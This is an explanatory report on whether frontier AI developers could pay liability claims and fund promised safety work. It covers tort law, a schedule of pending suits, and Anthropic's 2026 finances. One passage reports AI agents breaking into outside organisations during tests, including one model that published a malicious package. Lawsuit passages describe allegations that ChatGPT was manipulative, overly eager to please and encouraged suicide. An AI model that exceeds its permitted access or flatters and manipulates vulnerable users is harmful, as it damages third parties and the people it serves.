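# AI developers' ability to pay for harm and fund promised safety work, and how outsiders can verify it

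## What an outside assessor has to establish, and why it matters

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Any of them could one day owe money to people harmed by its systems. They have also promised safety work, such as testing models before release and guarding them against theft and misuse, and that work costs money every year, even when the company makes a loss.

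An outside assessor has to establish both whether a developer could pay for harm if a court ordered it to and whether it could fund the safety work it has promised. A company may be able to do one but not the other. It may have plenty of cash for next year's safety budget but far too little to pay for a catastrophe, or it may own enough to pay a large judgment eventually but be so short of cash this year that it cuts its safety staff.

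### Who asks, and why

People with a claim against a developer have the most direct interest in whether it can pay. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already requires developers to take reasonable care towards everyone they foreseeably put at risk. In one of the paper's examples, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines may have a good case and still collect little if the developer doesn't have the money to pay a judgment. They may also wait years for a judgment, sometimes decades, and most viable claims settle before then. A claimant's lawyer therefore has to estimate early on what the company will own much later.

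Insurers ask whether a developer can pay for harm because a policyholder with little of its own at stake has less reason to prevent accidents the insurer would pay for. Business customers ask because they may need to recover money from the developer when its product fails. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that developers can hardly sell to large companies without general liability and cyber policies.

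A large claim against a company leaves less money for its lenders and investors. Evidence from pollution cases suggests that bond and stock prices reflect this risk. A 2008 court ruling against the company Apex Oil made it harder for US firms to shed certain clean-up obligations in Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a bankrupt company. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues found in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* that bond and stock prices then fell at financially stressed firms with such obligations. Lenders' exposure to clean-up costs also seems to affect how much borrowers pollute. After a 1996 US law reduced that exposure, borrowers whose lenders faced less of this risk polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, according to Bellon in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*.

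Regulators also need to know whether a developer could pay for the harm it might cause, so they can judge how much to rely on lawsuits. The threat of being sued gives a developer that could pay some incentive to be careful. If a developer could not pay, van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law cannot supply a sufficient financial incentive and that regulators have to rely more on rules that apply before any harm occurs.

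### Limited liability, and two ways of being unable to pay

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders normally risk only the money they put into their shares. If a developer owes $100 billion and has $20 billion, claimants cannot collect the other $80 billion from its shareholders, however rich they are. A parent company is a shareholder too and has the same protection, so a rich parent would not necessarily have to pay the developer's debts. Courts sometimes set this protection aside and make a shareholder pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) lists this among the possible remedies for injurers who cannot pay, but an assessor should not count on it.

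A company may fail to pay because it is insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns, or because it is illiquid, meaning it cannot find the cash for a bill when the bill falls due. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in cash, $60 billion in data centres and no debts, and a court orders it to pay $20 billion. The company is solvent, but it has to borrow, sell property or issue new shares to pay the full amount. Suppose another developer has $30 billion in cash, no other assets, and $50 billion of debt that falls due in ten years. That company is insolvent, even though it can pay every bill this year.

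An AI company can be solvent and still lack the cash to pay a large claim, because much of what makes it valuable is hard to sell. Trout observed in 2025 that the younger developers' assets were mostly intangibles, such as algorithms and brands, or their staff's skills. Staff can leave, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce noncompete agreements. He thought OpenAI unlikely to have the cash on hand for a sudden liability of $20 billion. Investors might supply the money, or they might panic and try to pull out. His figures are now out of date, but an assessor still has to establish how much cash a developer has and who would supply more after an accident.

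A developer's ability to fund the safety work it has promised depends mostly on its liquidity. It has to pay salaries and computing bills every month, and a high valuation helps with those only if someone is willing to buy its shares or lend to it.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists and lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. Some people use the term only for defendants who own nothing, but Shavell uses it for anyone who would fall short by any amount. By his definition, even a very large company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

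His central point concerns what happens before the accident. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000, since either takes everything. The last $70,000 of harm has no effect on that person's choices. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, puts this as a formula. Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that care, H the harm if the accident happens, and A the company's assets. The company chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

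x + p(x) · min(H, A)

Here min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The cost to society is x + p(x) · H. If A is at least as large as H, the company's own cost equals society's, and the company takes the amount of care that is best for society. If A is smaller than H, the company takes too little care.

Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion and its model could cause $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $0.5 billion would lower the probability of the accident by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $1 billion to society (one per cent of $100 billion), twice the price of the precaution. But the company would lose only $20 billion in the accident, so the reduction is worth only $0.2 billion to the company, and it skips the precaution. It would need assets of at least $50 billion for the precaution to be worth buying.

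The same formula gives the size of the distortion. A company that minimises its own costs keeps spending on care until one more dollar lowers its expected payment by exactly one dollar. In symbols, 1 = −p′(x) · A, where p′(x) is the change in the probability of harm per extra dollar of care. When harm is five times assets, that last dollar prevents five dollars of expected harm, so the company skips all the precautions that would have prevented between one and five dollars of harm per dollar spent.

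Besides taking too little care, a judgment-proof company may take up an activity that it should leave alone. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Similarly, suppose that releasing an AI model would earn the developer $1 billion and carry a 2% chance of the $100 billion harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the release is expected to do more harm than good. But the developer expects to pay only $0.4 billion of that, so it goes ahead.

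Several conditions weaken this result. The formula describes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, the default rule for AI developers in the United States, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a precaution that meets the legal standard removes its entire expected liability. If the accident initially had a 4% chance of happening, the developer in the example would save 4% of $20 billion, or $0.8 billion, and would buy the precaution. At 2%, it would save $0.4 billion and still decline. This holds only if the standard is clear enough for the company to be sure of meeting it, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have not yet settled what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer.

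Who gets hurt also matters. Shavell notes that customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller a reason to be careful whatever its assets. Victims who never bought anything from the developer have no such influence, so the problem is worst for harms like the escaped worm.

A more technical objection is that when a company is near the limit of what it can pay, its future creditors partly fund its precautions, because claimants could otherwise have taken that money. In theory, this could even lead the company to take too much care. But the company gets this discount only if the accident happens, so the expected discount is tiny for a rare catastrophe. If the probability is 2%, the expected discount on a precaution costing $0.5 billion is about $10 million.

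### What a company fears most

In Shavell's basic model, a company's owners can lose only what the company has today. Owners of a growing company have more at stake, because bankruptcy would also cost them its future profits. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric worked out the consequences in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017), which Trout describes in detail. A company can go bankrupt because an accident creates a huge liability or because its profits are too low. Spending on precautions makes the first less likely and the second more likely. If the company mainly fears liability, it may take more care than Shavell's model predicts, and possibly more than is efficient. If it mainly fears low profits, it takes even less care than the model predicts.

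A simplified calculation shows that future profits can make owners either more or less willing to pay for precautions. Suppose the developer in the example has future profits worth $60 billion today, on top of its $20 billion of assets. The accident would now cost its owners $80 billion, so cutting its probability by one percentage point is worth $0.8 billion to them, and they buy the $0.5 billion precaution that they skipped before. But if money is so tight that paying for a precaution raises the chance of failure from low profits by 1.25 percentage points, the owners also risk losing $0.75 billion of future profits on average. That leaves a benefit of only $0.05 billion before subtracting the price of the precaution. They would then refuse even a $0.1 billion precaution that carried the same risk, although in the basic model they would have paid up to $0.2 billion.

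Evans and Gilpatric assumed that profits cluster around a single most likely level, but noted that this may not hold for a company making a major product launch that could succeed or fail outright. In that case, the care a company takes need not rise steadily with its assets. Several AI developers fit this description fairly well, so the result is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a prediction. A developer that loses money and depends on its next round of investment has more reason to fear low profits than Google or Meta, which can draw on large profitable businesses.

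Studies of polluting firms support the idea that firms take less care when they are in financial trouble. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) followed about 350 US firms that all eventually went bankrupt. As bankruptcy approached, the rate at which they released pollutants beyond their permitted limits rose by 50%, and after they filed it returned to its level from long before. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) found more spills at firms with low cash flow in the same year or earlier years. Spills were not associated with low cash flow in later years, which makes it less likely that they caused the shortage of money. Spills also rose when money became scarcer in two natural experiments, in which outside events changed firms' finances. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (2024) adds that firms pollute more intensively as distress grows, particularly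 where the risk of environmental liability is high. None of this evidence comes from AI companies, whose precautions consist largely of research and testing. But a delayed test may be even easier to hide than a leaking pipe, so it would be surprising if financial trouble did not also make AI companies less careful.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, doubts that thin assets are the main reason leading developers might take too little care. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. He puts more weight on the race for market share and on overconfidence. His view is plausible, but it rests on intuition about two people. If he is right, the incentive argument for assessing a developer's finances is weaker, but the compensation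 argument still holds, because people harmed by an AI system need the money regardless of what motivated the developer.

### The order of the assessment

An assessor first estimates H, the claims a developer could face, because whether the developer has enough money depends on the size of those claims. The assessor then estimates A, reducing the headline figures to what claimants could actually reach. Value that depends on unreleased models (those still in training, testing or internal use) needs a separate discount, because the accident that creates the debt may also stop their release. Insurance then adds to the funds, to the extent that the policies would pay out.

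From these figures the assessor can calculate a coverage ratio, the funds available divided by the claim, which is 0.2 in the example above. The assessor should also compare the cost of the promised safety work with the cash that will be available in the years when the work is due. Anthropic's 2026 S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, contains the fullest public figures for these calculations. Other developers can be compared with Anthropic only as far as their own disclosures allow. How far the results can be relied on depends on who has checked the figures. If the funds look too small, the assessor also has to establish whether anyone can make the developer set money aside before something goes wrong, through insurance, a bond or a trust fund.

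## Estimating what a developer could owe

An assessor can organise the claims against a developer as a schedule, with one row for each lawsuit, fine or possible accident. Each row gives the legal basis, the claimant, the likely size of the payment, the probability that the developer will have to make it, and the date when the money would fall due. If a row has probability p and size s, the expected total for n rows is

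p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

This total can mislead because a 1% chance of owing $200 billion adds as much to it as a certain debt of $2 billion. A developer with $20 billion could easily pay the certain debt but only a tenth of the larger one. The assessor should therefore keep the large, unlikely rows separate and check whether the developer could pay each in full. Debts in different rows also tend to come due together, since one model's failures can lead to private lawsuits, state lawsuits and fines in the same year.

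### Copyright claims

Anthropic's settlement with book authors is the best-documented example. The authors sued because the company had downloaded pirated copies of their books. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion in four instalments. The first two, of $300 million each, were due within five business days of the court's preliminary and final approvals, respectively. The other two, of $450 million each plus interest, are due within 12 and 24 months of preliminary approval, so the last is due by September 2027. These two can fall due sooner if Anthropic raises at least $5 billion in a new sale of preferred shares, or at least $10 billion by listing on the stock market. An assessor therefore needs the payment terms as well as the total to estimate what Anthropic owes in a given year.

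The case also shows how wide the range for a single row can be. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, covers 482,460 books, so Anthropic is paying about $3,100 per book before costs. According to the official notice to authors, the law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, so the same downloads could have cost Anthropic between $96 million and $72 billion. The settlement came to about 2% of the maximum. The authors had reason to accept it because the judge thought their case on the downloading was strong but not certain to succeed, and Anthropic had already asked an appeals court to review the decision that let them sue as a group.

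The date a developer pays may differ from the date victims receive the money. Anthropic must pay its instalments on schedule even if someone appeals, but class members generally have to wait until appeals against the settlement end. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three notices of appeal from August 2026, two of them from law firms that want a share of the fees.

The settlement leaves some copyright claims against Anthropic open. It does not cover the text its models produce, its conduct after 25 August 2025, or books not on the settlement's list. Owners of 1,802 listed books validly opted out, and Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since sued separately. Even at the maximum award, those 1,802 books would cost Anthropic about $270 million. In September 2025 Anthropic also faced suits from music publishers over song lyrics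 and from Reddit over its users' posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*.

Publishers have brought similar suits against Meta, and newspapers against OpenAI. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that none of those cases has yet produced the distinction that limited Anthropic's exposure, between training on books and pirating them. The first judge in the authors' case against Anthropic held that training on books could be lawful even if the company had acquired them unlawfully. If other courts agree, damages will depend on how many works a developer pirated; otherwise, they could depend on everything it trained on.

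### What a claimant has to prove

Most of the remaining rows depend on tort law. A claimant who sues for negligence has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and that courts give considerable weight to industry practice. A developer is therefore more likely to have to pay if it skips a test that all its rivals run. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer for the research organisation RAND, similarly finds that developers already face considerable exposure to liability, especially if they release models without the industry's leading safety practices, and that the outcome may differ from state to state.

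Product liability lets a claimant sue over a flaw in a product's design, manufacture or warnings, in some states without proving carelessness. American courts have traditionally applied it to products and not to services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service". In Garcia, an early ruling went against another chatbot company, Character Technologies. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. They probably differ because the judge was deciding only whether the claims could proceed. The parties settled before she reached the merits, so an assessor can't treat the ruling as established law.

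Strict liability, which applies however careful a company was, covers abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a town. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add new activities, and they usually decline to apply the rule once a dangerous object has left its maker's control. An accident during internal testing would therefore fit the rule better than a customer's misuse of a released model. The assessor should include this basis at a low probability, because it would remove the developer's best defence, which is that it took reasonable care.

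Claimants in Europe will have an easier route under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If technical complexity makes that proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order the company to disclose evidence. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a business whose servers were damaged by an AI agent would have to rely on other law.

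### Where proof of causation may fail

Causation is hard to prove in many of these claims. Someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI model, let alone which one. Even if she does, several companies may have contributed to the harm, such as the developer, a firm that modified the model and the one that built the application. Courts also tend not to hold a defendant liable when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable.

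OpenAI has made such arguments. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, after a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

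A California law stops AI companies from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to CNA's report on a fatal overdose, *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court*. The claimant still has to prove that the product caused the harm. As developers publish more about the dangers of their models, they may also find it harder to deny that a harm was foreseeable. Anthropic warns in its S-1 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such a warning can protect a company against claims by its shareholders, but it may also help someone outside the company who sues it for negligence.

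### Deaths and psychological harm linked to chatbots

On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California state courts. Four concerned people aged 17 to 48 who had died by suicide. The other three came from survivors who say that ChatGPT caused or reinforced their delusions. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists involuntary commitment, debt and damaged professional reputations among the survivors' losses. The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* reports that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and too eager to please.

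In February 2026 a California judge grouped these suits with five others, including the Raine case, before one court in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the order. Grouping the cases makes them cheaper to prepare for trial but does not decide who is right, and no court seems to have ruled on the merits since.

Many more suits have followed, including seven over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people were killed. The complaints allege that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged the attacker's account months earlier, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson (2026). If that is true, it weakens the argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the danger. One event can also lead to several suits. After a man killed his mother and then himself, both estates sued, and in April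 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside her estate's suit in state court, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

No court award yet shows what these claims are worth, so an assessor has to assume a figure. At $10 million per death, fifty successful claims would cost $500 million, a third of the authors' settlement, and 2,000 would cost $20 billion. The size of this class therefore depends mainly on how many people can bring similar claims. Social media litigation gives some idea of how quickly that number could grow. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* counts thousands of similar suits pending in the state.

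### Break-ins by AI agents

In 2026 agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems. Agents are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (AFP, August 2026) put the number of agents involved at almost 700. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

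Causation should be easier to prove here than in the chatbot cases, because the developer itself, not a customer or criminal, was running the agents, and it kept records of what they did. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues gave a similar example of plausible negligence, in which a model hacks into bank accounts while pursuing an innocent-looking goal.

The amount owed is harder to establish. In many US states, claimants have trouble recovering financial losses in negligence unless they also suffered injury or property damage. A victim may therefore be unable to recover the cost of staff time spent investigating a break-in. US computer-crime law also lets victims sue, but mostly for intentional intrusions, and courts have not settled whose intention counts when an agent acts against its developer's wishes. The known incidents probably belong in the schedule as small claims, but an agent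 that disabled a hospital network or erased a bank's records in a similar way could cause far larger losses.

### State lawsuits, fines and a suit to stop development

On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about ChatGPT's safety and harmed young people. They want civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Florida had filed a similar case in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the allegations echo those that Meta settled with state attorneys general in August, so a settlement is a realistic outcome. State consumer laws often set penalties per violation, so the possible total varies widely with the number of violations. At an assumed $5,000 each, 100,000 violations would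 cost $500 million and a million would cost $5 billion.

The limits on fines under the new AI laws are easier to calculate. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the limit would be $1.5 billion, as much as the authors' settlement. The limit rises to 7% or €35 million for practices that the Act bans. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek them. A developer would need a thousand violations to owe $1 billion, so California's penalties are too small to affect the assessment.

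On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups allege that the companies knowingly built technology that poses catastrophic risks and can't be reliably controlled, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They are suing under California's law on unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or enjoyment of the public at large. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, they want a court order against further development of the most advanced models, not compensation. The schedule therefore lists this lawsuit with a payment of roughly zero but a potentially enormous cost, because a developer that has to stop development may lose the income it needs for everything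 else. The eight states and Florida also want limits on OpenAI's development of new models.

### A sample schedule

The schedule below combines these claims for several developers. Someone assessing a single company would keep only the rows that apply to it. The chances of payment and the sizes given for chatbot harm and break-ins are rough judgements, which readers with better evidence should replace.

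| Claim | Claimant and legal basis | Likely size | Chance of payment | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' settlement (Anthropic) | Authors and publishers; copyright | $1.5bn | Almost certain | 2025 to September 2027 |
| Authors who opted out (Anthropic) | Authors and publishers; copyright | Up to $0.27bn for listed books | Likely, for a smaller sum | 2027 or later |
| Chatbot deaths and psychological harm (OpenAI) | Families and survivors; negligence, product liability | $0.1bn to $1bn for suits already filed | Likely for some | 2027 to 2030 |
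| State lawsuits (OpenAI) | Nine states; mainly consumer protection and public nuisance | Hundreds of millions to several billion | Likely, by settlement | 2027 to 2030 |
| Agent break-ins so far (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Affected organisations; negligence, computer-crime law | Below $0.1bn | Uncertain | Within a few years |
| EU fine (any developer) | European Commission; AI Act | Up to 3% of turnover | Low in any one year | One to several years after a breach |
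| Catastrophe (any developer) | Strangers to the developer; negligence, perhaps strict liability | $20bn to $1tn | Unknown | Years or decades after the event |

### Punitive damages for harm that nobody could collect

Ordinary damages equal the harm that has happened. Courts can add punitive damages, but normally only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should also add them when an AI system causes a smaller accident through the kind of failure that could cause a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe when it can afford to, since nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the courts. Weil would not require malice or recklessness in such cases. He also wants courts to treat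 the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

A simple version of the calculation divides the expected harm that the developer could not pay for by the probability of the smaller accident. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with assets of $20 billion, releases a model with a flaw that has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm and a 4% chance of causing a minor accident. The developer could not pay for $80 billion of the larger harm, so the expected unpaid harm is $80 million. Dividing that by 4% gives a punitive award of $2 billion after the minor accident. The prospect of that award would give the developer a reason to count the whole expected harm before the release.

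This works only if precautions against the small accident also reduce the risk of the large one. Weil would adjust the award to reflect how closely the two are connected. If a catastrophe came without any smaller accident first, there would be no case in which to award the money. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

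The award in this example also raises a constitutional problem. If the minor accident did $10 million of damage, the award would be 200 times the harm. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages will be valid. It has sometimes let courts consider the harm that conduct could have caused as well as the actual harm, which supports Weil's proposal, but probably not enough to justify a ratio of 200. For now, an assessor could reasonably allow for punitive damages of up to nine times the ordinary damages where there is evidence of recklessness, and treat Weil's larger awards as a possible change in the law.

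### Four claim sizes

Four round figures are enough to test a developer's finances against claims from the familiar to the catastrophic.

A $1.5 billion claim would equal what one AI developer has already agreed to pay in a settlement with authors. The developer got two years to pay.

The closest precedent for a $20 billion claim is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, after which BP agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claimants. BP paid in instalments out of a large and profitable oil business, and its total bill later passed $60 billion. The Californian utility PG&E, by contrast, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 when it expected wildfire claims of about $30 billion. A computer worm could also do damage on this scale. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a worm that Russian military hackers released in 2017, cost about $10 billion.

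Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation, clean-up and decommissioning after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, or about $190 billion at the time. The plant's owner, Tepco, could not have paid that alone and survived only because the state took control of it and advanced the money. At the $10 million per death assumed earlier, an AI accident that killed 20,000 people would cost $200 billion.

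No company has ever paid close to $1 trillion for an accident, but harm on that scale has happened. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the United States alone $16 trillion. If a developer's model helped someone start a much smaller pandemic, the harm could still exceed $1 trillion.

### Why past AI losses cannot give the odds

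The assessor can attach a rough probability to the $1.5 billion claim, but past AI losses are almost no help in estimating the probability of the others. About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 without an AI accident that cost $20 billion. If the annual probability of such an accident were a constant p, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − p)⁴. This falls below 5%, the usual statistical threshold, only when p exceeds 53%, so the record doesn't rule out even a 50% chance each year. Ruling out a 1% chance would take about 300 uneventful years. An assessor can still put the risk far below 50%, but the reasons have to come from something other than the loss record.

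Extrapolating from smaller losses doesn't give a reliable estimate of how likely a very large one is. Insurers often assume that the probability of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x^−α, where α describes how quickly large losses become rare. A $1 trillion loss is 667 times as large as a $1.5 billion one, so if α is 1, about one in 667 losses above $1.5 billion will also exceed $1 trillion. If α is 1.5, only about one in 17,000 will. Estimating α well takes dozens of large losses, and AI developers have publicly settled only one claim as large as $1.5 billion, for copying books. That settlement has very little to do with how often a model might help someone release a pathogen or shut down a power grid.

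Claims filed in 2025 mostly concern chatbots that talked to one person at a time, while agents in 2026 acted together and reached other companies' computers. Many customers also now use the same few models, so a single flaw could harm them all at once, and a record of separate accidents would not show how large the combined claim could be.

Even an assessor who knew the size of the harm couldn't be sure how much the developer would owe. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an enormous or indeterminate sum unfair. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage, the developer might therefore legally owe much less, and no court has yet had to decide how much.

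## Counting the money that claimants could reach

A balance sheet lists what a company owned and owed on a single date. Anthropic's changed so much in 2026 that two accurate reports can differ by more than $100 billion, so an assessor should date every figure. The accounts in the original S-1 end on 30 June, and those in the amended version on 30 September. Anthropic completed its sale of shares to the public on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the September accounts are unaudited.

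### Cash and short-term investments

On 30 June Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. These liquid assets, which a company can turn into cash within days or weeks, came to $131.7 billion. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

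Later reports, including NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*, give a cash figure of about $96 billion. Cash had fallen by $16 billion over the summer, evidently because Anthropic moved about $17 billion into short-term investments, which claimants could also reach. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* lists $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 September, or $131.9 billion together.

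Sacra also gives a total of $146.6 billion for "liquidity", which includes $14.8 billion that Anthropic could still borrow from its banks. The five-year, $15 billion credit line is secured, so the banks have first claim on the assets Anthropic pledged for it. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) adds that this security would end if two of the three main rating agencies rated Anthropic investment grade. Borrowing on the line would help Anthropic pay next month's bills, but each dollar borrowed would add a dollar of debt that ranks ahead of victims' claims. The banks might also refuse to lend after an accident. An assessor should therefore not count the unused credit as an asset.

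### The November share sale

Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The sale raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Anthropic also sold shares worth $26 billion privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia. The two sales brought Anthropic about $117.6 billion before fees.

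Several other totals are in circulation. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives an estimate of $84.6 billion after fees, which dates from 10 November, when Anthropic planned to sell fewer shares at a lower price. The often-quoted $81.3 billion leaves out the private sale and the extra shares the underwriting banks later bought.

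Adding the proceeds to the September balance gives about $249 billion. This figure for 20 November is rough because it ignores fees and everything Anthropic earned or spent after 30 September. Anthropic may also have paid off one small debt, the authors' settlement, because the $65 billion funding round in May and the listing in November probably both triggered early payment.

### Why most of the half-year loss was not cash spent

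Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, yet its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to the blog thezvi. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that the lender can exchange for 10 million shares, worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $300, the note is worth $3 billion to the lender. Because the company's obligation has grown, accounting rules require it to record a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid no money. When the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears, and the other shareholders bear the cost because they now own a smaller part of the company.

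The same charge came to $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The charge grew because Anthropic's valuation grew. By 30 June the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used only about $9 billion.

Operating income, which leaves out these revaluations, is more informative, but it still includes some costs that use no cash. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, as well as $5 billion of ordinary spending on computing capacity rented at short notice. An assessor should also check the cash flow statement, including spending on equipment, which accountants record separately from operating cash flow.

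### Why reports disagree about debt

Reports put Anthropic's debt at anywhere from zero to $900 billion, mostly because they count different things. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reported that Anthropic had no debt directly on its balance sheet on 30 June. The Business Times, citing the S-1, reported $6.2 billion on the same date, all in convertible notes owed to Amazon. The Business Times figure is more reliable because it comes from the filing and identifies the lender. The two figures may still be compatible if CoinGape counted the notes as future shares.

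thezvi recommends assuming that lenders have already converted such notes. That makes sense for an investor who expects the company to do well. A claimant should count a note as debt until the lender has actually converted it. After an accident that wiped out most of the share price, a lender with a choice would rather remain a creditor, and would then compete with the victims for the same money. Anthropic could also borrow another $77 billion through convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. As with the credit line, that would add as much debt as cash.

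Larger estimates include $98 billion that separate companies have raised, or arranged to raise, to buy chips for Anthropic. The largest, about $900 billion, is the sum of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases. A purchase commitment, which is a contract to buy goods or services later, usually stays off the balance sheet because the buyer doesn't owe the price until the supplier delivers.

### The computing commitments

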